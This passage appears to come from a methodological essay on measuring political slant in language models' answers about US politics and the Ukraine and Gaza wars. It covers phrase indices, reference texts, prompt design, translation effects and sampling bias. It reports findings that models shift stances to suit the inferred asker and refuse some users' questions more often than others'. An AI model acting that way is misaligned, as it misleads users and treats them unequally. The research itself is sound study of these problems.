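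The most important comparison missing from Rozado's study is with people who answer the same prompts. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) comes close to providing one. It compares biographies of American politicians in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, with Wikipedia's biographies of the same people. If Democratic phrases are more common in ordinary English, that should affect both encyclopedias and largely cancel out.

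They found that phrases typical of Republicans in Congress were more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but found no such difference for Democrats. Their main measure, a classifier that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals, gave similar results. In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republican biographies were further to the right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of 590 Democratic ones. Among politicians with a voting record in Congress, a biography's apparent slant rose about twice as steeply with the politician's conservatism on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

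Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They concede that their classifier cannot distinguish taking a side from describing someone's positions. Both points matter for Rozado's index because most of its texts are about people. A factual account of a Democrat who campaigned on gun violence will contain the phrase "gun violence", so choosing different public figures could change the same model's score.

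Prompts can also supply the phrases being counted. "Voting rights" is both one of Rozado's policy topics and a phrase on the Democratic list, so a model that repeats the topic adds to its Democratic count. Other topics, such as Second Amendment rights, could add to the Republican count. Every model received the same topics, so comparisons between models are safer than the claim that all of them lean left. Excluding the prompt's words from the count would be simple, but it would not exclude the related words that models use when writing about a topic.

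A model may also adopt the stance of the text it answers. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the phrase index from the 2021 Congressional Record and applied it to Reddit comments. Comments that people had probably written with a chatbot's help moved towards the stance of the post they answered. This evidence is indirect because the researchers had to guess which comments involved a chatbot. Their phrase scores also agreed only modestly with seven classifiers.

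### Newer models and a test on television

The models Rozado tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them several times. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a Washington Post test of six models from 2026. Most still leaned left, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most one-sided answers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose predecessors were at the left end of Rozado's ranking, presented both sides in 93% of cases. Google may have changed its models, or the two tests may measure different things, since a phrase count cannot measure whether an answer gives both sides.

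The Post's result depended heavily on its instructions, which limited answers to 30 words. The blog post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reran the test on GPT-5.5 and changed one thing at a time.

| Conditions | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% |
| Without the word limit | 62% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 15.8% |

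Some slant remained in the last condition. Under a stricter standard, which also counted answers that gave both sides but preferred one, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left at least slightly. Rozado's prompts did not force such short answers, but the rerun shows how much a score can depend on the way a researcher asks.

The most direct criticism of the phrase method comes from work on television. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a phrase model on speeches in Congress. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with legislators' ideology but at only 0.225 with human ratings of 250 television news segments. GPT-4o's ratings of the segments, on a scale from 0 to 100, correlated at 0.92 with the human ratings.

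These segments are about 800 words long, closer in length to a chatbot's answer than to a newspaper's yearly output. Rozado pooled thousands of texts per model, which reduces the noise but does not help if congressional phrases mean something different in another kind of writing. Rozado checked the index on news articles but not against human ratings of chatbot answers. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy's 2019 method also relies on word choice and reached 0.82 in the television study, so the fault does not lie in word counts themselves.

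### What carries over to a war

The same calculations can be used to study wars. Chi-squared ranking and the Jensen–Shannon divergence require only phrase counts from two groups of speakers, which could be Russian and Ukrainian officials instead of Republicans and Democrats. Giving every model the same prompts many times and comparing a model's text with a human text on the same matter also work for any subject.

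Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, compared 41,331 AI summaries with the news articles they summarized, some of which were about Russia and Ukraine or about Israel and the Middle East. On every topic, the summaries reduced political slant more often than they introduced it. But the researchers rated slant on the American left–right scale and by favour towards the two US parties, not towards the warring sides.

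A study of a war needs reference texts other than the Congressional Record, and finding them is hard enough to need separate treatment. Their date also matters, because recent texts may have been written with AI. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* finds that members of Congress and their staff now use AI widely, and that AI-written speeches are more socially progressive even after allowing for the legislator's ideology. The speeches Rozado used stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chatbots can have written few if any of them. Official statements on the war in Gaza all date from after that release. If one government drafts its statements with a chatbot and the other does not, the chatbot's language could resemble the first government's for that reason alone.

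The New York Times would be a poor filter for phrases about a war, because people dispute its coverage too. In every language studied, a replacement would have to exclude official jargon without favouring the phrases of one side's allies.

Prompts need more care than in the American study. Even the name of the war in Ukraine can favour a side, so researchers could vary it between prompts and leave it out of the phrase count. They should also report scores by theme, since Motoki et al. (2025) found that the degree and direction of ChatGPT's political skew depended on the theme. A model might use one side's language about civilian deaths and the other's about how the war began, and its average score could then be near zero.

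AllSides ratings also use a left–right scale, so they cannot be used to check an index of slant on a war. Human raters would have to judge which belligerent each outlet favours. LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT would need counterparts trained on each belligerent's texts, and if the index barely detected the slant of one of these, as happened with RightwingGPT, the zero point would again be in doubt.

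## Choosing reference texts that define the two sides of a war

To build a phrase index, researchers need speakers whose positions they know from something other than the speakers' words. For members of Congress, they can use party membership and constituency votes. In a war, they have to decide who speaks for each side. That choice determines what the score means, because a pro-Russian score shows only that a chatbot's wording resembles that of the particular Russians in the reference texts.

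### Governments and their media

Economists have already used the two governments as reference speakers for the war in Ukraine. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026) studied the European Union's March 2022 ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. It used GPT-4o-mini to label tweets about the war as pro-Russia, neutral or anti-Russia, and estimated that the ban cut the number of pro-Russia tweets by about 22% among EU users with links to the two outlets.

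*Censorship in democracy* checked the labels against a measure built from tweets by Russian and Ukrainian government accounts. Slides for an earlier version count 5,993 Russian and 9,451 Ukrainian government tweets from the month around the ban. The measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A user's tweet counts as more pro-Russian the closer its embedding is to those of the Russian government's tweets, relative to those of the Ukrainian government's. The labels and this measure broadly agreed, and the main results held with either.

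Even if the measures agree, both may be responding partly to subject matter. In the government tweets, the word stems "aggression", "invasion" and "occupi" are more common on the Ukrainian side, and "nato", "west" and "nazi" on the Russian side. "Aggression" is a judgment about the war, but "nato" mostly indicates a topic. Suppose an index used only "nato" and "invasion", and "nato" made up 80% of their combined uses in Russian tweets and 20% in Ukrainian ones. A chatbot explaining which countries joined NATO after the invasion might write "NATO" four times and "invasion" once. Its factual answer, that Finland and Sweden joined, would then get the same score as the Russian government's tweets.

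Government accounts can be used to measure how close a text is to the official line, but they leave out citizens who reject it. *Interpretable Models for Detecting Linguistic Variation in Russian Media* (Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb, 2025) reviews research in which independent Russian outlets mostly wrote "war" after the invasion, while state-affiliated ones often wrote "operation". The Russian end of an index built from government accounts therefore represents the Kremlin's position, which not all Russians share.

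The official line also varies with the audience. *Selling War at Home and Abroad* (2026) compares the state news agency RIA Novosti, which writes for Russians, with RT, which addresses foreigners. RIA emphasized the threat from the enemy more and the risks of the war less, while RT wrote more about the responsibility of other countries and the danger of nuclear escalation. Comparing a chatbot's English answers with RT and its Russian answers with RIA would match each outlet to its audience, but the chatbot could then get different scores in the two languages while saying the same thing in both.

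State media do offer a large volume of text in English and both national languages, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* confirms that the two countries' outlets take opposing stances on Crimea. For officials' own words, researchers could use the public posts by Ukrainian and Russian policymakers from 2019 to 2024 that Makhortykh, Kulichkina and Maikovska (2025) collected for *Evolution of wartime discourse on Telegram*. Because the posts begin three years before the full-scale invasion, they could help researchers distinguish phrases that arose from the war from those each country's politicians already used.

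Reference texts for a war go out of date, as those for American newspapers do. Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb cite a study that found Russian state media used "special military operation" less in 2023 than in 2022, while "Kyiv regime" became more common on Russian Telegram.

### Telegram channels

Telegram is a messaging service with public channels, many run by people close to the fighting. *Partial Mobilization* (2023) gathered 2.48 million messages from 732 channels by following the links on 16 Russian news sites between January and September 2022. Links make channels easy to find, but they don't establish which side a channel is on, since a news site can link to a channel it disputes.

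Nationality is also an unreliable label. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) traces narratives such as the claim that Ukraine is an artificial state, and gives examples of messages that spread from channels that actively promoted these narratives to channels that did not. Researchers who label whole channels would count such a message as typical of the wrong group. If they labelled individual messages instead, the index would depend on the labellers' judgment of what each side sounds like.

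The English-language channels have a bias of their own. Social Media Lab's *Who's Telling the Story of the Russia-Ukraine War on Telegram?* manually reviewed 55 verified channels and found that most leaned right or far right. If an index used these channels as the Russian reference, it might pick up the vocabulary of the Western far right.

### Comparing texts about the same event

In *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) scored language models using reference texts from news outlets and Telegram. They wrote neutral English statements about events in the war and paired each one with Russian-oriented and Ukrainian-oriented texts. They tested several models under several kinds of prompt and measured whether each output was closer in meaning to the Russian or the Ukrainian references.

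Matching by event removes much of the problem with "nato". If a statement concerns NATO, both sides' references should mention NATO, so the word no longer separates them. The references can still differ in which facts about the event they include, but that selection is part of slant.

Distance alone does not show what makes an output resemble one side. Shabat and colleagues therefore also analysed the outputs for five kinds of technique:

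- framing of the narrative
- emotional manipulation
- the credibility of sources
- social pressure and identity
- the naming of places

Each model kept its leaning and its characteristic mix of techniques when the prompt changed. Standard measures of factual accuracy did not capture these differences between models. This persistence is direct evidence that closeness to one side in this war can be a lasting property of a model.

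Resemblance to one side's texts is weaker evidence of propaganda, the word Shabat and colleagues use for these patterns, because an accurate answer can score as slanted, as with the shelled hospital. Style can also affect measures of meaning. Chatbots tend to write like news agencies, so if one side's references included more Telegram posts than the other's, a model could seem to favour the side with more news articles.

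### How economists scored Russian news on Ukraine

Simonov and Rao (2021), in *Demand for Online News under Government Control*, adapted the economics of press slant to an earlier stage of the same conflict. They wanted to know why Russians read government-controlled news sites when independent ones were available. They collected 3.9 million articles published between April 2013 and March 2015 by 48 Russian-language outlets. Ten outlets belonged to the government or to members of the ruling party, ten were independent, twenty were formally independent but open to government pressure, and eight were international or Ukrainian.

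Simonov and Rao identified an article's subject by the names of people, places and organisations in it, so any article that mentioned Ukraine counted as coverage of the crisis. Within those articles, they looked for slant only in words that were not names.

For each of 34,395 such words, they ranked the outlets by how often they used it and compared the average rank of the government outlets with that of the Ukrainian ones. Ranking prevents one outlet's unusual word use from dominating the result, as the Chicago Defender's use of "African American" dominated its score on the 2010 index. The government outlets overused 101 words and underused 27 by more than chance would explain. Research assistants then removed incidental words, leaving 26 pro-Russian and 7 pro-Ukrainian words.

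The government outlets wrote of Crimea's "reunion" with Russia and called Ukraine's military operation in the east "punitive" and "russophobic". The Ukrainian outlets wrote of "annexation", "occupation" and a "pseudo-referendum".

To score an outlet, Simonov and Rao calculated the share of its Ukraine articles that contained at least one pro-Russian word, and the share with at least one pro-Ukrainian word. They converted each share to standard deviations from the average outlet, then subtracted the pro-Ukrainian figure from the pro-Russian one. An outlet one standard deviation above average in pro-Russian words and half a standard deviation below average in pro-Ukrainian words would score 1.5. The conversion keeps the longer list of pro-Russian words from pushing every outlet's score towards Russia.

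The scores correlated at 0.84 with research assistants' manual classification of the outlets. This is much higher than the 0.40 correlation between the 2010 index and readers' ratings of American newspapers, although the Russian outlets also differed more sharply from one another. International outlets scored close to the Ukrainian ones, and independent Russian outlets fell in between. Lifenews, which had ties to the security services, was the most pro-Russian of the outlets open to government pressure.

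The same calculation could be applied to a chatbot's answers in Russian, but the word list would need replacing. "Anti-terroristic", one of the pro-Ukrainian words, echoes the official name of an operation that ended in 2018. Only three Ukrainian outlets defined the pro-Ukrainian end of the scale. The independent Russian outlets would also be harder to study today, because Russia restricted access to many of them within weeks of the 2022 invasion (FREE Policy Briefs, 2026).

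Treating every name as a subject can also miss slant in this war, because the choice of name can indicate a side. Ukraine renamed the city of Krasnoarmeysk (from the Russian for "Red Army") Pokrovsk in 2016, and Russia still uses the Soviet name. Simonov and Rao's method would leave out that choice, whereas Shabat and colleagues give place naming its own category.

### An example with paired terms

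Researchers can also hold the subject fixed by comparing two versions of the same text. In 2023 a leading editor of the Russian Wikipedia launched a copy that complies with Russian law. Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026), in *Modeling Linguistic Imprints of War Propaganda in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared both versions of 13,048 articles that had invasion-related changes in the copy. They ranked words by how much each contributed to the difference between the versions.

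About a fifth of the most distinctive words in the original were direct terms for the war, such as "invasion" and "aggression". In the copy, 14% were euphemisms or parts of them, including "special military operation". Another 34% concerned Russian administration of the territories, partly because many articles repeated the same template sentences. Most of the distinctive words were not rival descriptions of the fighting, even though the comparison used the same articles from both versions.

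Researchers can pair rival terms by hand. For each group of texts, the invented figures below give uses of the Russian side's term as a share of all uses of either the Russian or the Ukrainian side's term.

| Russian side's term / Ukrainian side's term | Ukrainian texts | Russian texts | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "special military operation" / "full-scale invasion" | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| "reunion with Crimea" / "annexation of Crimea" | 10% | 90% | 10% |
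| "Donetsk People's Republic" / "occupied Donetsk region" | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The formula of the 2010 index still works if the Ukrainian texts are scored 0 and the Russian texts 1. For each pair, *a* is the Ukrainian share, *b* is the Russian share minus the Ukrainian share, and *f* is the chatbot's share. The first two pairs add nothing to the numerator because the chatbot's share equals the Ukrainian share. The third adds 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.32. The denominator is 0.9² + 0.8² + 0.8² = 2.09, so the score is about 0.15.

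This small movement towards Russia may be an error. Suppose the chatbot referred to the territory 20 times and used the Russian side's name ten times, but eight of those ten read "the self-proclaimed Donetsk People's Republic". Writers who add "self-proclaimed" reject the claim implied by the name, and Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb found the word to be typical of the original Wikipedia. Counting those eight uses with the Ukrainian side lowers the chatbot's share of Russian-side names to 10% and its score to 0. A program that counts phrases of up to three words would not make this correction, because the full expression has four.

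To score 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, a chatbot would have to call the invasion a "special military operation" about half the time, and few readers outside Russia would consider that balanced.

Pairs of terms also don't detect omissions. The editors of the Wikipedia copy deleted words such as "war" and "invasion" more often than they replaced them. A chatbot that described a ruined city without saying who had shelled it might use neither term of any pair, so it would get no score.

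### Speeches paired with votes

Using votes would make a war index more like the American original, because votes record a speaker's position independently of the speaker's language. The index could pair governments' speeches at the United Nations with their votes on resolutions about the war, or legislators' speeches with their votes on sending arms or aid.

With UN speeches, researchers would fit a line for each phrase to predict how often a country's speeches use it from how the country votes. The score would describe a government's diplomatic position on the resolutions, not public opinion or the press. The UN publishes its debates in six languages, so speeches from many countries are available in translations made to the same standard. The six include English, Russian and Arabic but not Ukrainian or Hebrew.

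The votes are lopsided, however. In March 2022 the General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Five countries are too few to define one end of a scale, because a single delegation's habits of wording could determine the weight of a phrase. Researchers would have to rely on the abstainers, who may have abstained more to protect trade or arms supplies than out of sympathy with Russia.

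Legislators are more evenly divided. In April 2024 the US House of Representatives approved aid to Ukraine by 311 votes to 112, and all 112 opponents were Republicans. An index fitted to that vote would reflect the differences between the parties, so the phrase "southern border" might count as pro-Russian. Comparing the 112 only with the 101 Republicans who voted for the aid would largely solve this problem. But the score would still measure support for arming Ukraine, and a member can oppose the cost without accepting any of Russia's arguments. The speeches are also in the legislature's language, so an index from Congress would suit only answers in English.

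Casarin, Peruzzi and Steel (2023), in *Media Bias and Polarization*, adapted the 2010 newspaper index to other languages and used it to score news outlets in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They combined this score with data on how many Facebook users commented on the pages of both outlets in a pair, assuming that outlets with similar politics share more commenters. Their results agreed with a Pew Research Center survey.

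The European study estimated the model's parameters separately for each country, so the text score did not have to mean the same thing in German as in Italian. A war index could likewise compare chatbots only within a language. But the study's scores describe outlets' general political leaning, so the earlier difficulty with the left–right scale applies to them too.

### Models that need no labelled speakers

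Wordscores, an early technique from political science, needs reference texts with known positions, but its successor Wordfish estimates positions from speeches alone. The text-based ideal point model, which Vafa, Naidu and Blei introduced in 2020, also needs only the speeches and estimates topics and positions together. *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches* (Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün, 2022) extends the model to follow changes over time.

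In the model, the expected number of times that phrase *v* appears in speech *i* by speaker *s* is

Σ θᵢₖ βₖᵥ exp(xₛ ηₖᵥ)

The sum runs over topics *k*. θ is how much of the speech concerns a topic, and β is how often a neutral speaker uses the phrase on that topic. *x* is the speaker's position, and η is how strongly use of the phrase on that topic depends on *x*. A neutral speaker has *x* = 0, which makes the exponential 1. If η is 0.7 for "proxy war" in speeches about Ukraine, a speaker at *x* = 1 uses the phrase about twice as often as a neutral speaker, and a speaker at *x* = −1 uses it about half as often.

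This addresses the confusion between subject and wording more directly than the 2010 index does. Talking about NATO at length raises θ for that topic, but only unusual wording within the topic changes *x*.

The drawback is that researchers can't specify which disagreement the model should measure. Hofmarcher and colleagues fitted it to 614,613 Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017 without party labels. The parties' estimated positions did not differ notably before the 1990s but differed widely afterwards, so the earlier estimates must have reflected something other than party. In speeches about a war, the main difference might be between diplomats and soldiers, or between regions of the world.

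The gap between the parties' average positions had a correlation of 0.77 with the gap in their voting records. This supports the trend over time but is weak evidence that the model places individual senators correctly, because both gaps grew over the period. The direction of the scale is also arbitrary, so researchers still need a few speakers whose side they know to tell which end represents which side.

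The model could treat a chatbot as another speaker. If the data included several chatbots, though, the largest difference in language might be between people and chatbots.

### Why one scale may fail for Gaza

In the Ukraine war, each end of the scale has a recognised government. In the Gaza war, it is unclear who should define the Palestinian end. Hamas governed the territory when the war began, while its rival, the Palestinian Authority, speaks for Palestinians at the UN. Aid agencies and relatives of the dead use different language from both. On the Israeli side, families of hostages have criticised their government's conduct of the war. An answer that condemns both Hamas's attack and Israel's bombing has no obvious place on a line between Hamas and the Israeli government.

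Votes alone don't establish which side of a war a legislator supports. When the US House approved aid to Israel in April 2024, 37 Democrats and 21 Republicans voted against it. Many of the Democrats objected to Israel's conduct, while some Republicans objected to the spending. Hofmarcher and colleagues note more generally that a vote against a bill can mean it goes too far or not far enough. At the Security Council, members also disputed the wording. In December 2023 the United States would not support a call for a "cessation of hostilities" but would accept a "suspension", according to The Intercept (2024).

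One remedy is to report a separate similarity score for each actor. Simonov and Rao calculate pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian shares separately, then subtract one from the other as the final step. A study of Gaza could skip the subtraction and add more groups.

Another approach is to do without reference texts and compare how the same author treats each side's people. AlShebli and colleagues did this by counting words of doubt around Israeli and Palestinian casualty figures. The Intercept also analysed Gaza coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Los Angeles Times, and reported a consistent bias against Palestinians. It was judging competitors, so its conclusion calls for more caution than an academic study's. Such counts measure how an author treats victims, which can differ from whether the author agrees with a belligerent. A newspaper could describe Palestinian deaths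 in detail and still accept Israel's reasons for fighting.

*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) applies similar counts to what four language models wrote about Ukraine. The models named Russia before Ukraine about 79% to 86% of the time. They used "despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" 30 times and the reverse construction, in which Ukraine holds despite Russian challenges, 6 times. The study treats these patterns as framing that favours Russia. But Russia was on the offensive for much of the war, and there is good reason to put Russia first in an answer about whether its army will take a town. Without reference texts, researchers need another standard for how often each construction should appear.

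### What translation does to the counts

Translation can create or erase the differences that a phrase index counts. Russian state media often use the single word *spetsoperatsiya*, which an index of two- and three-word phrases does not count by itself. If a translator renders it as "special military operation", the same index counts two two-word phrases and one three-word phrase. The Russian word for war, *voyna*, becomes "war" and still adds nothing by itself. The Russian side would then seem to have a large distinctive vocabulary, even though much of it came from one word.

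Spelling causes a similar problem. English has "Luhansk", from Ukrainian, and "Lugansk", from Russian, and many readers take the choice as a political signal. Russian text has only one usual spelling, so a program that translates it has to pick an English one. If it always picks "Lugansk", the index will treat that spelling as a mark of the Russian side, even though it came from the translation program.

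Translation into English removes other signals. Russian speakers can say "in Ukraine" with the preposition *na*, which Russian officials use, or with *v*, which the Ukrainian government prefers because it is the usual form for independent states. Both become "in" in English. Even an index built from Russian texts would lose the distinction if researchers deleted common words before counting, as they usually do.

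Researchers could avoid translation by choosing texts from both sides that were written in the same language, as Simonov and Rao did with Ukrainian outlets that publish in Russian. The index would then apply only to answers in Russian, and its Ukrainian end would represent what Ukrainian editors write for people who read Russian. Multilingual embeddings, which *Partial Mobilization* used to match articles and messages, can compare texts across languages without a phrase list. But if the embedding model places texts closer together just because they share a language, a chatbot's English answers would seem to favour whichever side supplied more of its reference texts in English.

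## Collecting model answers and estimating slant from them

Gentzkow and Shapiro could score a newspaper on what it had already printed. The closest equivalent for a language model is its conversations with users, which companies mostly keep private, so researchers write their own prompts and score the answers. The score describes only those answers. The same model might describe a battle in Gaza evenly and still write a one-sided speech about it for a user who asks for one.

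### Choosing the prompts

Real requests are the best guide to what users end up reading. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots and used GPT-4 to help pick out those that asked for writing on a political issue. To turn these into templates, annotators replaced the subject of each message with a placeholder and removed any words that favoured a side, but kept misspellings such as "poeem". Combining 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, gave 2.49 million prompts.

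They tested eight models on a sample of 1,000 templates, with five answers per prompt. When the prompt was neutral, every model took the same stance in most of its answers on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those its stance was positive or negative rather than neutral. Models usually took a side when told to, but less readily if they leaned strongly the other way by default. A study of a war could use the same templates and also count how often a model complies when a user asks it to defend each side.

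Answers to realistic prompts reflect the tendencies of users as well as those of the model. If most people who ask about Gaza support one side and their wording reflects this, the average answer may lean that way even if the model would accommodate the other side's supporters just as much.

Asking for a summary of one event gives researchers more control. They can supply the text, as Xia and colleagues did when comparing AI summaries with the original articles, or ask the model to describe the event from memory. A supplied text has its own slant, so researchers should score it too and measure the difference between its score and the summary's. An answer from memory also depends on which facts the model has learned and which of those it includes.

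Matched prompts change one feature of a question and keep the rest the same. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether Britain should give military aid to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". They then asked the same question about "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". They covered ten topics and ran each prompt five times. In answers of up to 50 words, changing the terms moved the average stance towards the side whose terms the question used, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale for Ukraine and 0.82 for Gaza, the largest shifts of any topic. The two Ukraine questions are not quite equivalent, because "unprovoked" makes a claim about how the war began.

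A model's answer to a neutral question may not lie midway between its answers to two questions slanted in opposite directions. Averaged over both kinds of framing in the study, prompts that favoured one side moved the models 0.74 points from their answers to ordinary survey questions, while prompts that favoured the other side moved them 0.23 points. Researchers therefore need to ask a neutral version of each question as well as the two slanted ones.

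Another kind of matched prompt swaps the belligerents. The swap is a better test when the same treatment would be reasonable for both, as when the prompt requests a letter of condolence to the family of a dead soldier. Asking why Russia rejected a ceasefire and then why Ukraine did is a poor test if only one of them rejected it, because accurate answers will differ.

### Repeated words and refused questions

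An answer may echo a phrase from its prompt, such as "special military operation", which would then count as Russian wording. Researchers who prevent this by deleting the prompt's phrases before counting should delete the phrases of both prompt versions from all the answers. This removes the echo but not the change in stance. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had language models rate the stance of each answer instead of counting phrases, and still found the shift.

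Prompts also contain clues about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that models' scores on the same political survey questions changed with the stated identity of the person asking. In a question about Ukraine, the spelling "Kiev" or "Kyiv" might be enough to shift the answer. It's hard to write a prompt with no such clues, so it makes sense to vary them and report how much the score changes.

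Refusals can distort a comparison if a model declines some users' questions more often than others'. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave the models a short description of the user before asking survey questions. On Gaza, Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model from Meta, refused on the first attempt 65% of the time for users described as conservative and 50% of the time for those described as liberal. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 4.5% of the questions on Gaza and 2.5% on Ukraine, but 72% on abortion.

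Researchers can check how much missing answers matter by filling them in first with the values most favourable to the finding, and then with the least favourable. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the gap between answers to liberal and to conservative users was 0.61 points, but the possible range ran from −0.05 to 1.15, so in the extreme case the missing answers could have reversed the result. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which seldom refused, the range was only 0.676 to 0.682.

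Open questions seem to avoid much of this problem. All ten models in the study answered every open question, none of which asked for the model's opinion. A model can still avoid the substance without refusing, for instance by saying only that the matter is sensitive. Röttger and colleagues put refusals in a separate category. A study based on listed phrases needs another category for answers that contain none of them.

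### Settings, updates and retrieval

Consumer chatbots give the model a system prompt (the company's standing instructions) and sometimes notes from the user's earlier conversations. Researchers who use the programming interface for developers can usually write the system prompt themselves. Their results are easier to repeat but further from what ordinary users see. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also switched off the reasoning step that some newer models take before answering, so their figures may not hold for a chatbot that uses it.

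Some researchers make a model always choose the most probable next word fragment, so that it tends to give the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which gave eight models a political questionnaire in 14 languages, warns that this setting can hide the variation in a model's answers and make the result more sensitive to the prompt's wording. Collecting several answers to the same prompt at the ordinary random setting is more informative.

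Companies also update models, sometimes without changing the name that users see. If researchers ask all their questions in Russian on Monday and all their questions in Ukrainian on Tuesday, an overnight update could look like an effect of language. Asking the questions in random order prevents this, and recording the exact model version and the date lets others know what was tested.

Researchers can turn retrieval off to study what the model learned in training, or leave it on to study what users read, but they should report the two sets of results separately. If retrieval is on, they should save the pages the model fetched and collect the answers they want to compare within a few hours of each other, before new pages appear.

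### The same document in Russian and Ukrainian

*The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) tested whether the language of the prompt changes how a chatbot interprets a political text. The text was a statement that Ukrainian civil society groups published in May 2019, days after Volodymyr Zelensky became president. It set out "red lines" for him, such as separate negotiations with Russia and delays in joining NATO and the EU.

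In January 2026, Smirnov held two conversations with ChatGPT 5.2 through its ordinary web interface, one in Russian and one in Ukrainian. Both started from the English version of the statement. Smirnov asked ChatGPT to translate it, then to analyse its political meaning, and then to describe the signatories and their interests. The prompts had the same meaning in both languages and contained no loaded words.

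| ChatGPT's description of | In Russian | In Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| the statement | "manifesto of limited sovereignty" | "political declaration of conditions of loyalty" |
| the signatories | "quasi-elite" | "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" |
| their role | "ideological supervision" | "normative restraint from below" |

The two conversations differed in slant rather than accuracy. Both dated the statement correctly, gave Zelensky's share of the vote as 73% and noted that no trade unions or other mass-membership organisations had signed. Smirnov treats neither wording as neutral, tracing the Russian wording to Russian state media, which portray Ukrainian campaign groups as unelected and foreign-funded, and the Ukrainian wording to Western liberal political science.

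One conversation per language is very little evidence. If ChatGPT gave a hostile reading half the time in either language, a single pair of conversations would come out hostile in Russian and friendly in Ukrainian one time in four. Smirnov acknowledges this problem and relies on the three stages to provide several observations. But ChatGPT read its earlier answers before writing each new one, so hostile wording in the translation could have affected all the later answers. Smirnov also studied only one document and compared the answers qualitatively.

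Chupilkin's much larger study, with ten repetitions in each language, also found answers in Russian less favourable to Ukraine than answers in Ukrainian. Although it used fixed answers, it makes it less likely that the direction of Smirnov's result was due to chance. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* points out that machine translation can change the stance of a question, so anyone repeating the experiment with more documents should have speakers of both languages check the prompts.

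### How much one phrase reveals

With a few hundred answers in each language, a researcher could count phrases instead of reading the answers closely. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) measure how much two groups, such as political parties, differ in their language. They imagine an observer who knows how often each party uses every phrase but not which party a speaker belongs to. The observer starts by considering both parties equally likely, then hears one phrase and updates. Their measure, partisanship, is the average probability the observer then assigns to the speaker's true party. It is 50% if the parties speak identically and 100% if they have no phrases in common.

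For each phrase, let *r* be its share of all the phrases Republicans use and *d* its share of those Democrats use. After hearing the phrase, the observer believes that the speaker is a Republican with probability

ρ = r / (r + d)

and the average over both parties and all phrases is

partisanship = ½ Σ rρ + ½ Σ d(1 − ρ)

In 2005, "death tax" made up 89% of Republican and 15% of Democratic uses of the two phrases "death tax" and "estate tax". If these were the only phrases, ρ would be 0.856 for "death tax" and 0.115 for "estate tax", and partisanship would be about 77%.

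The same formula can compare two chatbots, or one chatbot's answers in two languages, but it measures only how much the answers differ. Two chatbots could differ greatly in style without either favouring Russia or Ukraine, so researchers still need reference texts to find the direction of any slant.

### Why small samples seem to differ

Suppose two groups each draw 1,000 phrases at random from the same 1,000 equally likely ones. Their language does not differ, so the true value is 50%, but putting the observed shares into the formula gives about 72%.

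The error comes from rare phrases. A phrase that appears only once in the sample appears in only one group, so the formula treats it as a perfect clue. If a phrase appears twice, both uses fall in the same group about half the time, which the formula scores as 100%. Otherwise they split between the groups, which it scores as 50%, so the average is 75%. For a phrase that appears *n* times, the average is (*n* + 1) / (2*n*).

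| Uses of the phrase in both groups together | Share of all phrase uses | Average probability given to the true group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 100% |
| 2 | 27% | 75% |
| 3 | 27% | 67% |
| 4 | 18% | 62.5% |
| 5 or more | 14% | about 59% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the middle one, is 72%. This estimate has finite-sample bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 phrases per group, the naive estimate would be 52.5%. A chatbot with short answers can therefore appear to have more distinctive language than one with long answers, just because there is less text to count.

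Gentzkow and colleagues found the same problem in speeches to Congress from 1873 to 2016, which contained 508,352 different phrases. When they assigned speakers to parties at random, the naive estimate stayed far above 50%, and it was further off in sessions with less speech. Taken at face value, the naive estimate implied that the parties' language had differed more in the past than it does today. Dropping rare phrases left a significant bias, even when they removed 99% of all phrases.

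### Two ways to correct the bias

The leave-out estimator scores each speaker with values of ρ calculated only from the other speakers:

estimate = ½ × (average over Republicans of Σ qρ′) + ½ × (average over Democrats of Σ q(1 − ρ′))

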